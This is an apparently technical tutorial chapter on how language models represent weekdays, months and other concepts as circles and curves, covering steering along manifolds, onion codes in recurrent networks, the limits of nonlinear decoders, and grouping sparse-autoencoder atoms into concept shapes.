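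The two studies are compatible because they intervened in different places. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word "August", in early layers, where it supplies the starting month to the rest of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition happens later, at the last token, in a base-10 code that doesn't depend on the length of the year. The calendar circle returns in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. The answer circle in layer 25 of Mistral may also be a result of the calculation rather than part of it, but Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral could still use a clock.

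Weekdays fit this explanation less neatly than months. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday answers into ordinary sums, the results were 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 and Saturday were 10. But steering worked most consistently when they counted Saturday as 0, and they have no good explanation for either numbering. The two numberings may be compatible, because the researchers steered weekdays only on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where 0 and 10 are the same point.

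Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that count forwards. They did not test "four months before July" or the number of months between two dates, and the model may answer those differently.

In a concept store, the row for the calendar circle should therefore record the token and layers where changing the circle affects the answer. Someone could use the row to replace August with May at the word "August" in an early layer, but they would need the number circles to change the sum at layer 18.

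## Testing whether the points between known values mean anything

Replacing August with May moves an activation from one known value to another. With a fitted circle, it is also possible to move the activation to a point between two values. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, so the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday is 25.7° past Tuesday. Its activation is as easy to compute as Tuesday's. A concept store could keep the whole circle and let users choose any angle, or keep only the seven points for the days.

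The ring is a useful description only if the arcs between the days carry meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call this belief the "continuous manifold assumption" in *Spokes, Not a Ring*. If it holds, ordinary inputs should sometimes produce activations on the arcs, and later layers should treat those activations as intermediate values. For weekdays, the point halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday might represent midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days it is.

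### Early and late on the same day

In the circles found with sparse autoencoders, the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues tested whether other inputs would fall between the corners. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven day names. Activations for the "very early" phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the "very late" phrases lay closer to the next day. The words "morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

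This fits a ring that represents time continuously, but a plot of activations can't show whether the model uses the shift. It also doesn't show whether words unrelated to time would move the days just as far.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues steered a model through the arcs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and worked at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer:

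1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, and average those that share an answer. This gives seven centroids.
2. Fit a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through the centroids in order.
3. Record the model's probability for each day, plus one probability for all other words, and average these by answer too. Fit a second closed curve through the square roots of the averages. (With square roots, ordinary straight-line distance is a sensible measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.)
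4. Move the activation in 50 steps from one day's centroid to another's, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and compare the resulting probabilities with the second curve.

A straight line between distant days passes close to the centre of the circle. On a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint between them, (0.05, 0.22), is 0.22 from the centre and between 0.81 and 1.22 from each of the seven days, so it is not close to any of them. The point halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each.

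When the researchers steered along the curve, the probability shifted from each day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any day. Readers can compare the two paths in the interactive version of Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*.

The researchers also tested months, letters of the alphabet and ages. In each cell below, the first number is for the curved path and the second for the straight line:

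| Task | Correlation of distances | Energy | Reverse test (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

The correlation column shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the curve of probabilities. Energy measures how far the model's outputs deviate from that curve during steering, so lower is better. Steering along the activation curve reduced energy by a factor of 2.8 on average.

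In the reverse test, the researchers first chose a path of probabilities along the second curve, then adjusted a path through activation space until steering along it produced those probabilities. The search started from the straight line and found a path that lay closer to the activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean that the path lay exactly on the curve.

This is good evidence that a curve is a better route than a straight line between distant values, but weaker evidence that the arcs between neighbouring values mean anything. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, so it could beat the straight line even if those were the only meaningful points on the way. Between neighbouring days the two routes barely differ. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre. A comparison between the curve and a chain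 of straight segments from each day to the next could test the arcs themselves.

The distance correlations don't settle the matter either, because for points between the days, both distances come from fitted curves. The two steering methods also differed in more than their paths. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This may explain some of the difference in energy.

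### Steps and spokes

Gupta and colleagues built the ring in the same way but steered much earlier in the network. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and changed the activation at the word "Monday" in layer 2:

new activation = a + σ(u) − c

Here, a is the sentence's activation, c is the centroid for Monday, and σ(u) is the chosen point on the ring. If σ(u) is the centroid for Tuesday, the intervention adds the difference between two centroids, which is an ordinary steering vector. The researchers moved σ(u) around the ring at a constant speed and recorded what happened at the full stop.

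The model's output changed in steps. It stayed almost the same while the point was near a day, then changed quickly on the arc to the next day. The activations in later layers did the same, and the contrast between slow and quick change grew from layer to layer.

To map this more finely, the researchers measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 changes the layer 28 activation. Earlier studies had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie where sensitivity is low, so low sensitivity suggests that a point is natural for the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map showed seven zones of low sensitivity, one centred on each day. The zones extended beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

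The size of the effect depends on the direction of the tiny change. These ratios compare the sensitivity between days with the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference:

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern is clear for movement along the ring, which is what matters for a representation that can hold any angle. The pattern is modest when all directions are combined, and it hardly appears in GPT-2 XL.

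The steps might only reflect that English has seven words for days, each with its own logit. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed all the weekday words from the output before measuring the change. The effect shrank, but seven peaks remained. The output for randomly chosen sets of other words also changed in the same pattern.

### Looking for something on the arcs

Even if the output changes in steps, the arcs between days could be meaningful if some inputs naturally produced activations there. Gupta and colleagues first tried clock times, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." If the arc from one noon to the next covered 24 hours evenly, 6 pm would lie about 13° past noon and 11 pm about 24° past it. The largest shift they found was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart.

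The shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues reported, but phrases such as "very rainy" moved the days about as far. The model represents clock time mostly along a direction at 88° to the plane of the days.

A steering test confirmed this. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the expected hour from the model's predictions. Moving "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed the expected hour by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). They then took the average difference between late and early times and removed the part that runs along the ring. Steering by the same distance in the remaining direction made the expected time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign.

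The researchers tested uncertainty with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop and measured its angle and distance from the centre.

As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre instead of around the ring. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. For days two apart, the activations' average distance from the nearest spoke stayed at about 0.2 of the gap between neighbouring days. Once a sentence favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same pattern, although the clusters for neighbouring days were too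 close together to separate cleanly.

Averaging the activations would have hidden this result. Suppose half the activations for "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday" sit at Monday on a circle of radius 1, and half at Wednesday. Their average is 0.62 from the centre in the direction of Tuesday, which none of the sentences mention. Anyone looking for intermediate values therefore has to plot individual activations as well as centroids.

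The researchers also searched ordinary web text and found no sign that it systematically fills the arcs. Together, these tests count against the two most plausible meanings for the arcs, but they can't rule out a meaning nobody has thought to test.

### Why the choice of layer matters

Much of the disagreement about smoothness comes from which layer the researchers steered. At layer 28, only a few layers remain before the output. If those layers do little more than turn the activation into a score for each day, a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday will give both days equal probability. This would happen even if no real sentence produced such an activation, so smooth output after late steering is poor evidence that the arcs are part of the model's own representation.

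An early change passes through many more layers, which can enlarge some differences and suppress others. As an illustration, suppose a point 40% of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday starts with a 40% share of Wednesday, and each layer changes a share p to

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

After three layers, a share of 40% has become 4%, and a share of 60% has become 96%. A gradual change at the start therefore becomes a step at the end, and adding layers makes the step steeper. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes a similar process for steering in general, in which later layers pull a changed activation back towards a natural one, and steering works by moving the activation across a boundary into a region where those layers pull it towards a different natural activation.

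Gupta and colleagues tested the explanation on the same kind of question Wurgaft and colleagues used. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 produced stepwise change, while steering at the answer position in layer 28 produced smooth change.

These two tests differ in token as well as layer, and it would be hard to change the layer alone. Steering at the word for the starting day produced the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position did not work until layer 18, and its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. The early test therefore changes the model's representation of the starting day, while the late one changes its representation of the answer. The model could represent the starting day discretely even if it represents the answer as a continuous mixture.

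The uncertainty test also used layer 28, but it does not fully resolve this because it measured activations at the end of a statement, where the model is not about to name a day. A closer test would use questions on which the model is uncertain between Tuesday and Wednesday, and check whether its activations at the answer position lie on the arc. Wurgaft and colleagues found a related result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked about longer intervals, up to 20 days, the model became less certain, and its activations formed a series of separate rings, one for each range of intervals. Steering around a ring still moved through the days in order, so that model also represents uncertainty along a separate dimension.

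Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, tested the curves without relying on smoothness. They picked random points on a spline through the centroids for days or years, steered a model towards each point, and checked whether it wrote about the concept. Almost every random point falls between two centroids, so this mostly tests the arcs between them. Splines did about as well as the best other method, although no method consistently beat prompting. Steering towards points on the arcs can therefore produce sensible text. But a point 30% of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday counts as a success if the model writes about Tuesday, so a ring with seven steps could also pass this test.

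Gupta and colleagues don't claim that the circle is spurious, since the days lie in calendar order around it. They note that nobody fully understands why regions of low sensitivity exist, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. They add that the high sensitivity between days might partly reflect the spline, which is only one way to join the centroids, and that days of the week may be especially likely to have discrete representations because they are discrete themselves. The paper appeared in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat or challenge it.

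### Concepts that vary continuously

Many concepts have intermediate values in the real world. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* that two photographs of bananas never show exactly the same yellow, whereas the token for "yellow" always starts from the same vector. A model that processes images therefore receives many shades for which a text model receives only one word.

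*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that these models represent hue as a continuous closed curve. The curve is an uneven circle because the hues that English speakers call green lie close together. The representation of colour may therefore be continuous and still cluster around named categories. But this finding describes only where the activations lie. A test like Gupta and colleagues' would steer the model between two greens, then from green to blue, and check whether the output changes gradually. Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work.

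Wurgaft and colleagues tested a continuous quantity, the position of a car, in a small network trained to predict the next frame of a video game where the goal is to drive the car out of a valley. They averaged the activations within narrow ranges of position and fitted a curve through the averages. When they steered along the curve, the predicted images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place. These images are better evidence than the other result, a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the curve and distances between the network's "beliefs" about position. The researchers calculated those beliefs from distances to points on the same curve, so some of the correlation comes from the method itself.

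*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides a similar test in a language model, using normal distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line from the activations for 300 towards those for 700 moved the model's predictions to a mean of 500 but spread them too widely. This would be expected if the model mixed the distributions around 300 and 700, since an equal mixture has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Steering along a curve through the activations for intermediate means kept the predictions close to the correct shape.

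A continuous concept can have usable intermediate values without lying on a curve such as a ring. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, 2026) studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another, such as "gave her the book" over "gave the book to her". Zhou found a low-dimensional direction for this preference in steering vectors and edited the vectors to chosen target values. The model's choice of structure shifted systematically with the edits.

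Concepts like these can also be tested at values left out of the fit. For ages from 10 to 100, one can fit the curve to every fifth age, predict the activation for 42, and compare the prediction with the real centroid for 42. Steering to the predicted point in an early layer should then make the model behave as it does when the text gives the age as 42. Weekdays don't allow this test because there is no real day between Tuesday and Wednesday to compare with, so it is safer to record only seven points and their order.

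## Telling a nonlinear code from a multidimensional one

Researchers often call the circle of weekdays "nonlinear", although a dot product can pick out any single day on it. They use the same word for codes that no dot product can read. The word can stand for three different claims about a concept:

| Claim | Example | Can dot products read it? |
|---|---|---|
| It fills a flat subspace of several dimensions | Truth, with a second direction that flips for statements containing "not" | Yes |
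| Its values lie on a curve inside such a subspace | Days of the week on a circle | Yes, one day at a time |
| No linear readout recovers it | A letter's place in a sequence, stored by size | No |

Only the third claim would make a stored vector useless for reading the concept.

### What "linear" means

Some of the confusion comes from an early definition. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah explains that his team had defined linear representations in a way that mixed two ideas. One is that every feature has a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he considers more important. It requires two properties:

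- Composition as addition: the model represents two features together by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: multiplying a feature's vector by a number makes the feature stronger or weaker without changing its meaning.

A circle can have both properties. If Monday is at (1, 0), then (0.5, 0) is a weaker Monday, and rotating the vector without changing its length leads to Tuesday. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that activations move towards the centre when a sentence leaves the day uncertain. The ray from the centre through any point on the circle works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a single vector is enough for "Monday".

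Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. They call them nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. The first version of their paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and after the discussion it caused, they changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

Olah also asks when a family of values is one multidimensional feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggests that continuity is a sign of a single multidimensional feature, for example if the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lay between those of Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues looked for something very similar and did not find it. By this standard, the weekdays may be seven one-dimensional features that happen to form a ring.

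Whether a dot product can read a concept also depends on which property of the concept one is trying to read. A straight line across the circle of days can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the other three days. If the circle also bends into further dimensions, as it does in Mistral 7B, a dot product may be able to make this split too. Anyone who claims that a linear readout fails should therefore state which property they tried to read and how many dimensions they used.

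### Onion codes

The clearest example of the third claim comes from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single list of numbers, its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks encoded a symbol's position in the magnitude of the symbol's vector instead of its direction.

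Suppose a network stores three letters by adding their vectors with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The total amount of the letter A in the state then shows where A occurred:

| Amount of A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with A | none | 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | all |
| Is the third letter A? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

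A threshold of 0.5 on the amount of A shows whether the first letter is A. No single threshold can show whether the third letter is A, because the answer alternates between yes and no as the amount of A increases. The best threshold gets only five of the eight cases right. Measuring the other letters does not help. In sequences of only A and B, for example, the amount of B is always 1.11 minus the amount of A, so it adds no information.

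One can still recover the third letter by removing the others in order. If the amount is 1.01, the first letter must be A. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.01, which is too small for the second letter to be A, so the third is. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. It outputs the symbol with the largest weight, receives that symbol back as input, and removes it from the state. Each weight here is a tenth of the one before, but any ratio below one half works, because each symbol then outweighs all the later ones combined.

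The number of dimensions in a code does not show whether it is linear. The onion code has only one dimension per letter but cannot be read with a dot product, while every day in the two-dimensional weekday circle can be. The onion code also lacks intensity as scaling, because making a letter's vector ten times smaller moves the letter to the next position.

Csordás and colleagues tested which code the networks used by trying to change individual symbols in the state and checking whether the network then repeated the changed sequence. They first used a form of distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they learned one vector per symbol and a size for each position. To replace a symbol, they subtracted the old vector and added the new one, both scaled to the size for that position.

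| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly, no change | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Success with one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Of the three, only the onion code explains the two smallest networks. It also does well in the largest networks, although they have a separate subspace for each position. The researchers suspect that the onion code's learned magnitudes can imitate how the larger networks store symbols. A successful intervention is therefore not enough to identify the code without comparing rival explanations.

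In the networks with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a small neural network recovered 4%, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%. So even a general nonlinear probe can miss a nonlinear code, and its failure does not show that the information is absent.

Using sizes reduces the number of directions these networks need. There are nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position, too many to keep well apart in 64 dimensions, but the onion code needs only 30 directions. Whether a network uses the onion code also depends on how it reads its memory. When the researchers trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own output back, a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences.

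### Are there onion codes in large language models?

Nobody seems to have found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they point out that an onion code suits reading a sequence in order or in reverse but not looking up an arbitrary item. Packing a sequence into one activation is also less necessary in a transformer, because its attention layers can retrieve information from earlier tokens.

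Csordás and colleagues note that language models have to fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream. This creates pressure to compress them, and in theory reading features nonlinearly requires far fewer dimensions than reading them linearly. Most methods search only for linear codes, so the lack of known nonlinear codes is weak evidence that none exist.

Some claims of nonlinear encoding rely on the ambiguity of the word "nonlinear". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that there is strong evidence of nonlinear encoding in neural networks. They cite the weekday circles, the number helix and onion codes, among other work. The circles and the helix lie in flat subspaces, and the onion codes come from small recurrent networks.

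### Beliefs on a curve

*The Shape of Beliefs* probably provides the best-studied example of the second claim in a language model. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly show which distribution it expects. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the true distribution.

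The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100. In a separate set of lists, they kept the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. In a PCA of the activations, each set formed a smooth curve. Models from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families showed similar shapes.

Linear probes can still read the mean from these curves. With one probe for each mean, they identified the correct mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. For some curves, projecting onto a single direction even recovers the position along the curve exactly. For example, on the parabola (t, t²), the first coordinate is t.

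In the model, one direction was not enough for the whole range. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 did worse the further the test pair was from its training pair. A curve would explain this, because the direction from one value to the next keeps changing. But a probe with a fixed threshold would also fail on a straight line, because it would put both 400 and 450 on the "350" side. A test for curvature based on transfer between pairs should therefore keep the probe's direction and refit its threshold for each pair.

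The researchers also tested whether the mean and the standard deviation combine by addition. Starting from the activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they added the shift for a new mean from one curve and the shift for a new standard deviation from the other. The results did not match the real centroids. A concept store with a separate entry for each quantity would therefore give wrong activations for many combinations. This does not necessarily violate Olah's definition, because the mean and the standard deviation may be two parameters of one feature.

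The model's activations also do not always stay on the curve of means. When the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adapted quickly, but the predictions became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Because the model can make wide predictions without steering, the wide predictions under straight-line steering are not enough to show that steering put the model in an unnatural state. The activations may still differ in the two cases.

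An earlier example of a belief with a complicated shape comes from Shai and colleagues (2024). According to Engels and colleagues, Shai's group trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. The group predicted, and then confirmed, that the transformer would represent the probabilities of the next token in a fractal pattern. With three possible tokens, the probabilities add up to 1, so each set of them is a point in a flat triangle. If the model stores the probabilities as coordinates, a dot product can read each one, however intricate the pattern inside the triangle is.

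### Why a powerful decoder proves little

A powerful enough nonlinear decoder can succeed whatever the model does, which limits what researchers can learn by trying one after linear probes fail. Sutter and colleagues show this for distributed alignment search. They replaced its usual linear map with a more flexible one, a neural network that can run in both directions. The network converts an activation into new coordinates, the researcher replaces some of these with coordinates from another prompt, and the network then runs in reverse to convert the result back into an activation.

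They prove that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map of this kind makes the two match perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has an activation that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table. The swapped coordinates identify the answer the algorithm should give, and the map sends them to an activation that produces that answer. This match doesn't show how the network normally finds its answers.

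The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. They looked for this step in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, the swaps succeeded almost perfectly even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training.

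Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. This makes linear maps more informative. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Flexible maps can also hide where a calculation happens. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so they did not show this difference.

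The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or that it works on new cases. Maps trained on one set of names generalised to new sentences with those names but failed with different names. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. They connect this question to an old problem in the philosophy of computation: if any mapping between physical states and computational states counts, it is too easy to claim that an object carries out a computation.

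### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the search to linear maps only partly solves the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that varies with the concept and another that changes the output.

In a simplified version of their example, each activation has two numbers. The first controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. The second records the gender of the subject and has no effect on later layers. "The man" is at (−1, −3) and "the woman" is at (−1, 3), so the model continues both with "is".

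Now suppose training finds the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together. The reading along it is proportional to the sum of the two numbers, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. Giving the man the woman's reading adds 3 to both his numbers, which makes them (2, 0), and the model writes "are". The reverse swap subtracts 3 from both the woman's numbers, which makes them (−4, 0), and the model writes "is". It looks as if the model gives women plural verbs, although gender has no effect on the verb when the model runs normally.

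We can check for this by adding the real difference between the two activations, (0, 6), to the man's activation. The result is (−1, 3), which still leads to "is". If a trained direction changes the output but the real difference between examples does not, the direction may have combined two unrelated things. This check needs examples in which nothing else that affects the answer changes with the concept.

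*Parasite Features* reports such false matches in pretrained language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A high swap score is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a concept. The evidence is stronger for Llama's calendar arithmetic, because copying the same subspace into unrelated sums also worked.

### Controls for a nonlinear claim

Before concluding that a model stores a concept nonlinearly, a tester should rule out simpler explanations:

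1. Try linear readouts with several directions, and try other definitions of the concept, such as "mine" against "yours" in the Othello model.
2. Check that the linear test can succeed in a comparable network. Csordás and colleagues ran theirs on networks with 64 numbers that did not receive their own output. The search for pairs of symbols succeeded 95% of the time there, compared with 1% in the networks with onion codes.
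3. Run the nonlinear decoder on a copy of the model with random weights. If it does about as well as on the trained model, its success is not evidence of anything the model learned.
4. Test on values that the decoder never saw in training, such as new names, and not only on new sentences.
5. Give each value a random but fixed label and train the decoder again. If it learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it is probably memorising.
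6. Start with a small decoder and enlarge it step by step, reporting the score at each size. There is no agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity, so readers need to see both.
7. Propose a specific code and test what makes it different. The onion intervention reached 87% in the networks with 64 numbers, but only 21% when the researchers fixed the parameters that let the size vary properly with position.

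## Recovering a concept split across many learned features

A published SAE often has a label for each atom, but its dictionary doesn't mark which atoms are parts of the same circle or curve. What those atoms represent depends partly on how many atoms the SAE allows to fire (have nonzero strength) at once.

### Three ways to cover a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat an activation as a sum of points, each on the shape of one concept:

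x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

For a sentence about a cold Monday, m₁ might be Monday's point on the circle of days and m₂ a point on a curve of temperatures. Only a few concepts contribute to any one activation. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, the sum reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers use the sum as a working assumption and do not claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

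An SAE captures a shape if one small, fixed group of atoms can rebuild every point on it. The group may have no more atoms than the flat subspace around the shape has dimensions. A circle therefore gets two atoms, although a single angle gives the position on it. When an SAE uses more atoms than this and gives them different parts of the shape, Bhalla and colleagues call the result tiling. They distinguish a clean form, shattering, from a messier one, dilution. For the seven days, the possibilities might look like this:

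| Regime | Atoms in total | Atoms that fire for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2, which span the circle's plane | Both |
| Shattering | 7, one for each day | 1 |
| Dilution | 14, each covering two neighbouring days | 4 |

All three can reconstruct the activations well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one an SAE has learned.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is guaranteed under certain conditions. Suppose a shape lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k of the dictionary's atoms, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs every point on the shape with an error of at most λ, then those k atoms alone reconstruct it with an error proportional to λ.

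The limit on the cosine between atoms is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. A dictionary with ten atoms spaced evenly around a circle exceeds the limit, because neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.81. The proof also assumes that the strengths are chosen by an idealised procedure rather than the SAE's own encoder. This procedure allows negative strengths, which most SAEs do not. With only nonnegative strengths, two atoms at right angles can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin.

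### Shapes that the researchers knew in advance

To see which regime SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of points from four shapes. They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to fire per example.

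Capture was scored by picking, one at a time, the atoms that explained most of a shape's variance and setting all other atoms to zero. If a circle keeps nearly all its variance with two atoms left, the SAE has captured it. Capture was best when about four atoms could fire. With fewer, the same atom was used for several unrelated shapes. Allowing many more led to dilution, where several redundant atoms fired at each point.

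Even the best setting can't have captured the shapes completely. Each shape needs 2.6 atoms on average, so reconstructing four at once takes about ten active atoms. An SAE limited to four active atoms has only one per shape. This may be why the grouping method described below gave its cleanest results with about 8 to 16 active atoms instead of four.

The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and most let 64, 128 or 256 fire at a time. The main analysis kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test concepts included days, years, colours, temperatures, ages and places.

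None of these SAEs captured the shapes compactly. The reconstruction of each shape kept improving as the researchers allowed more atoms, even when the atoms far outnumbered the shape's dimensions, which puts the SAEs in the dilution regime. For calendar years, many atoms were active once every ten years, so they tracked the last digit, while others covered a decade. An atom of the first kind groups 1913 with 1923 rather than with 1914. Anyone who found it alone would have little reason to think it belonged to a timeline.

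### Finding the group from what fires together

If a shape's atoms are scattered through a dictionary, we should be able to find them by recording which atoms fire together. But raw counts are a poor guide, because some atoms fire on almost every input, and two atoms may fire together only because each fires with a third.

Bhalla and colleagues deal with both problems by fitting an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. The original model describes a material as many tiny magnets that each point up or down, and it gives each pair a number for how strongly the two prefer to match. Here, atoms of the SAE take the place of the magnets, with s = 1 for an atom that fires and s = −1 for one that does not:

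probability of a pattern ∝ exp( sum of hᵢsᵢ over atoms + sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over pairs )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be on or off together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on. It is zero if, once we know the states of all the other atoms, knowing whether i is on doesn't help predict whether j is.

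Two atoms with both h's at zero and a coupling of 1 are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to match as to differ, so they match 88% of the time. With a coupling of −1, they match 12% of the time. If atoms A and B each have a coupling of 1 with a third atom, C, and none with each other, they still match 79% of the time, because both tend to match C. A table of raw matches would link A and B, but the Ising model correctly gives them a coupling of zero.

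Exact fitting would require a sum over every possible pattern, and 512 atoms have 2⁵¹² of them. The researchers instead choose the numbers that best predict each atom from all the others, with a penalty that favours few couplings. The whole procedure is:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record which atoms fire on each.
2. Fit the couplings.
3. Ignore the signs of the couplings, and use a standard clustering algorithm for networks to find groups of atoms with strong couplings among themselves.
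4. Apply PCA to the strengths of each group's atoms. A sharp drop after the first few components suggests a low-dimensional shape.
5. Project the original activations onto the subspace that the group's atoms span, and plot the result.

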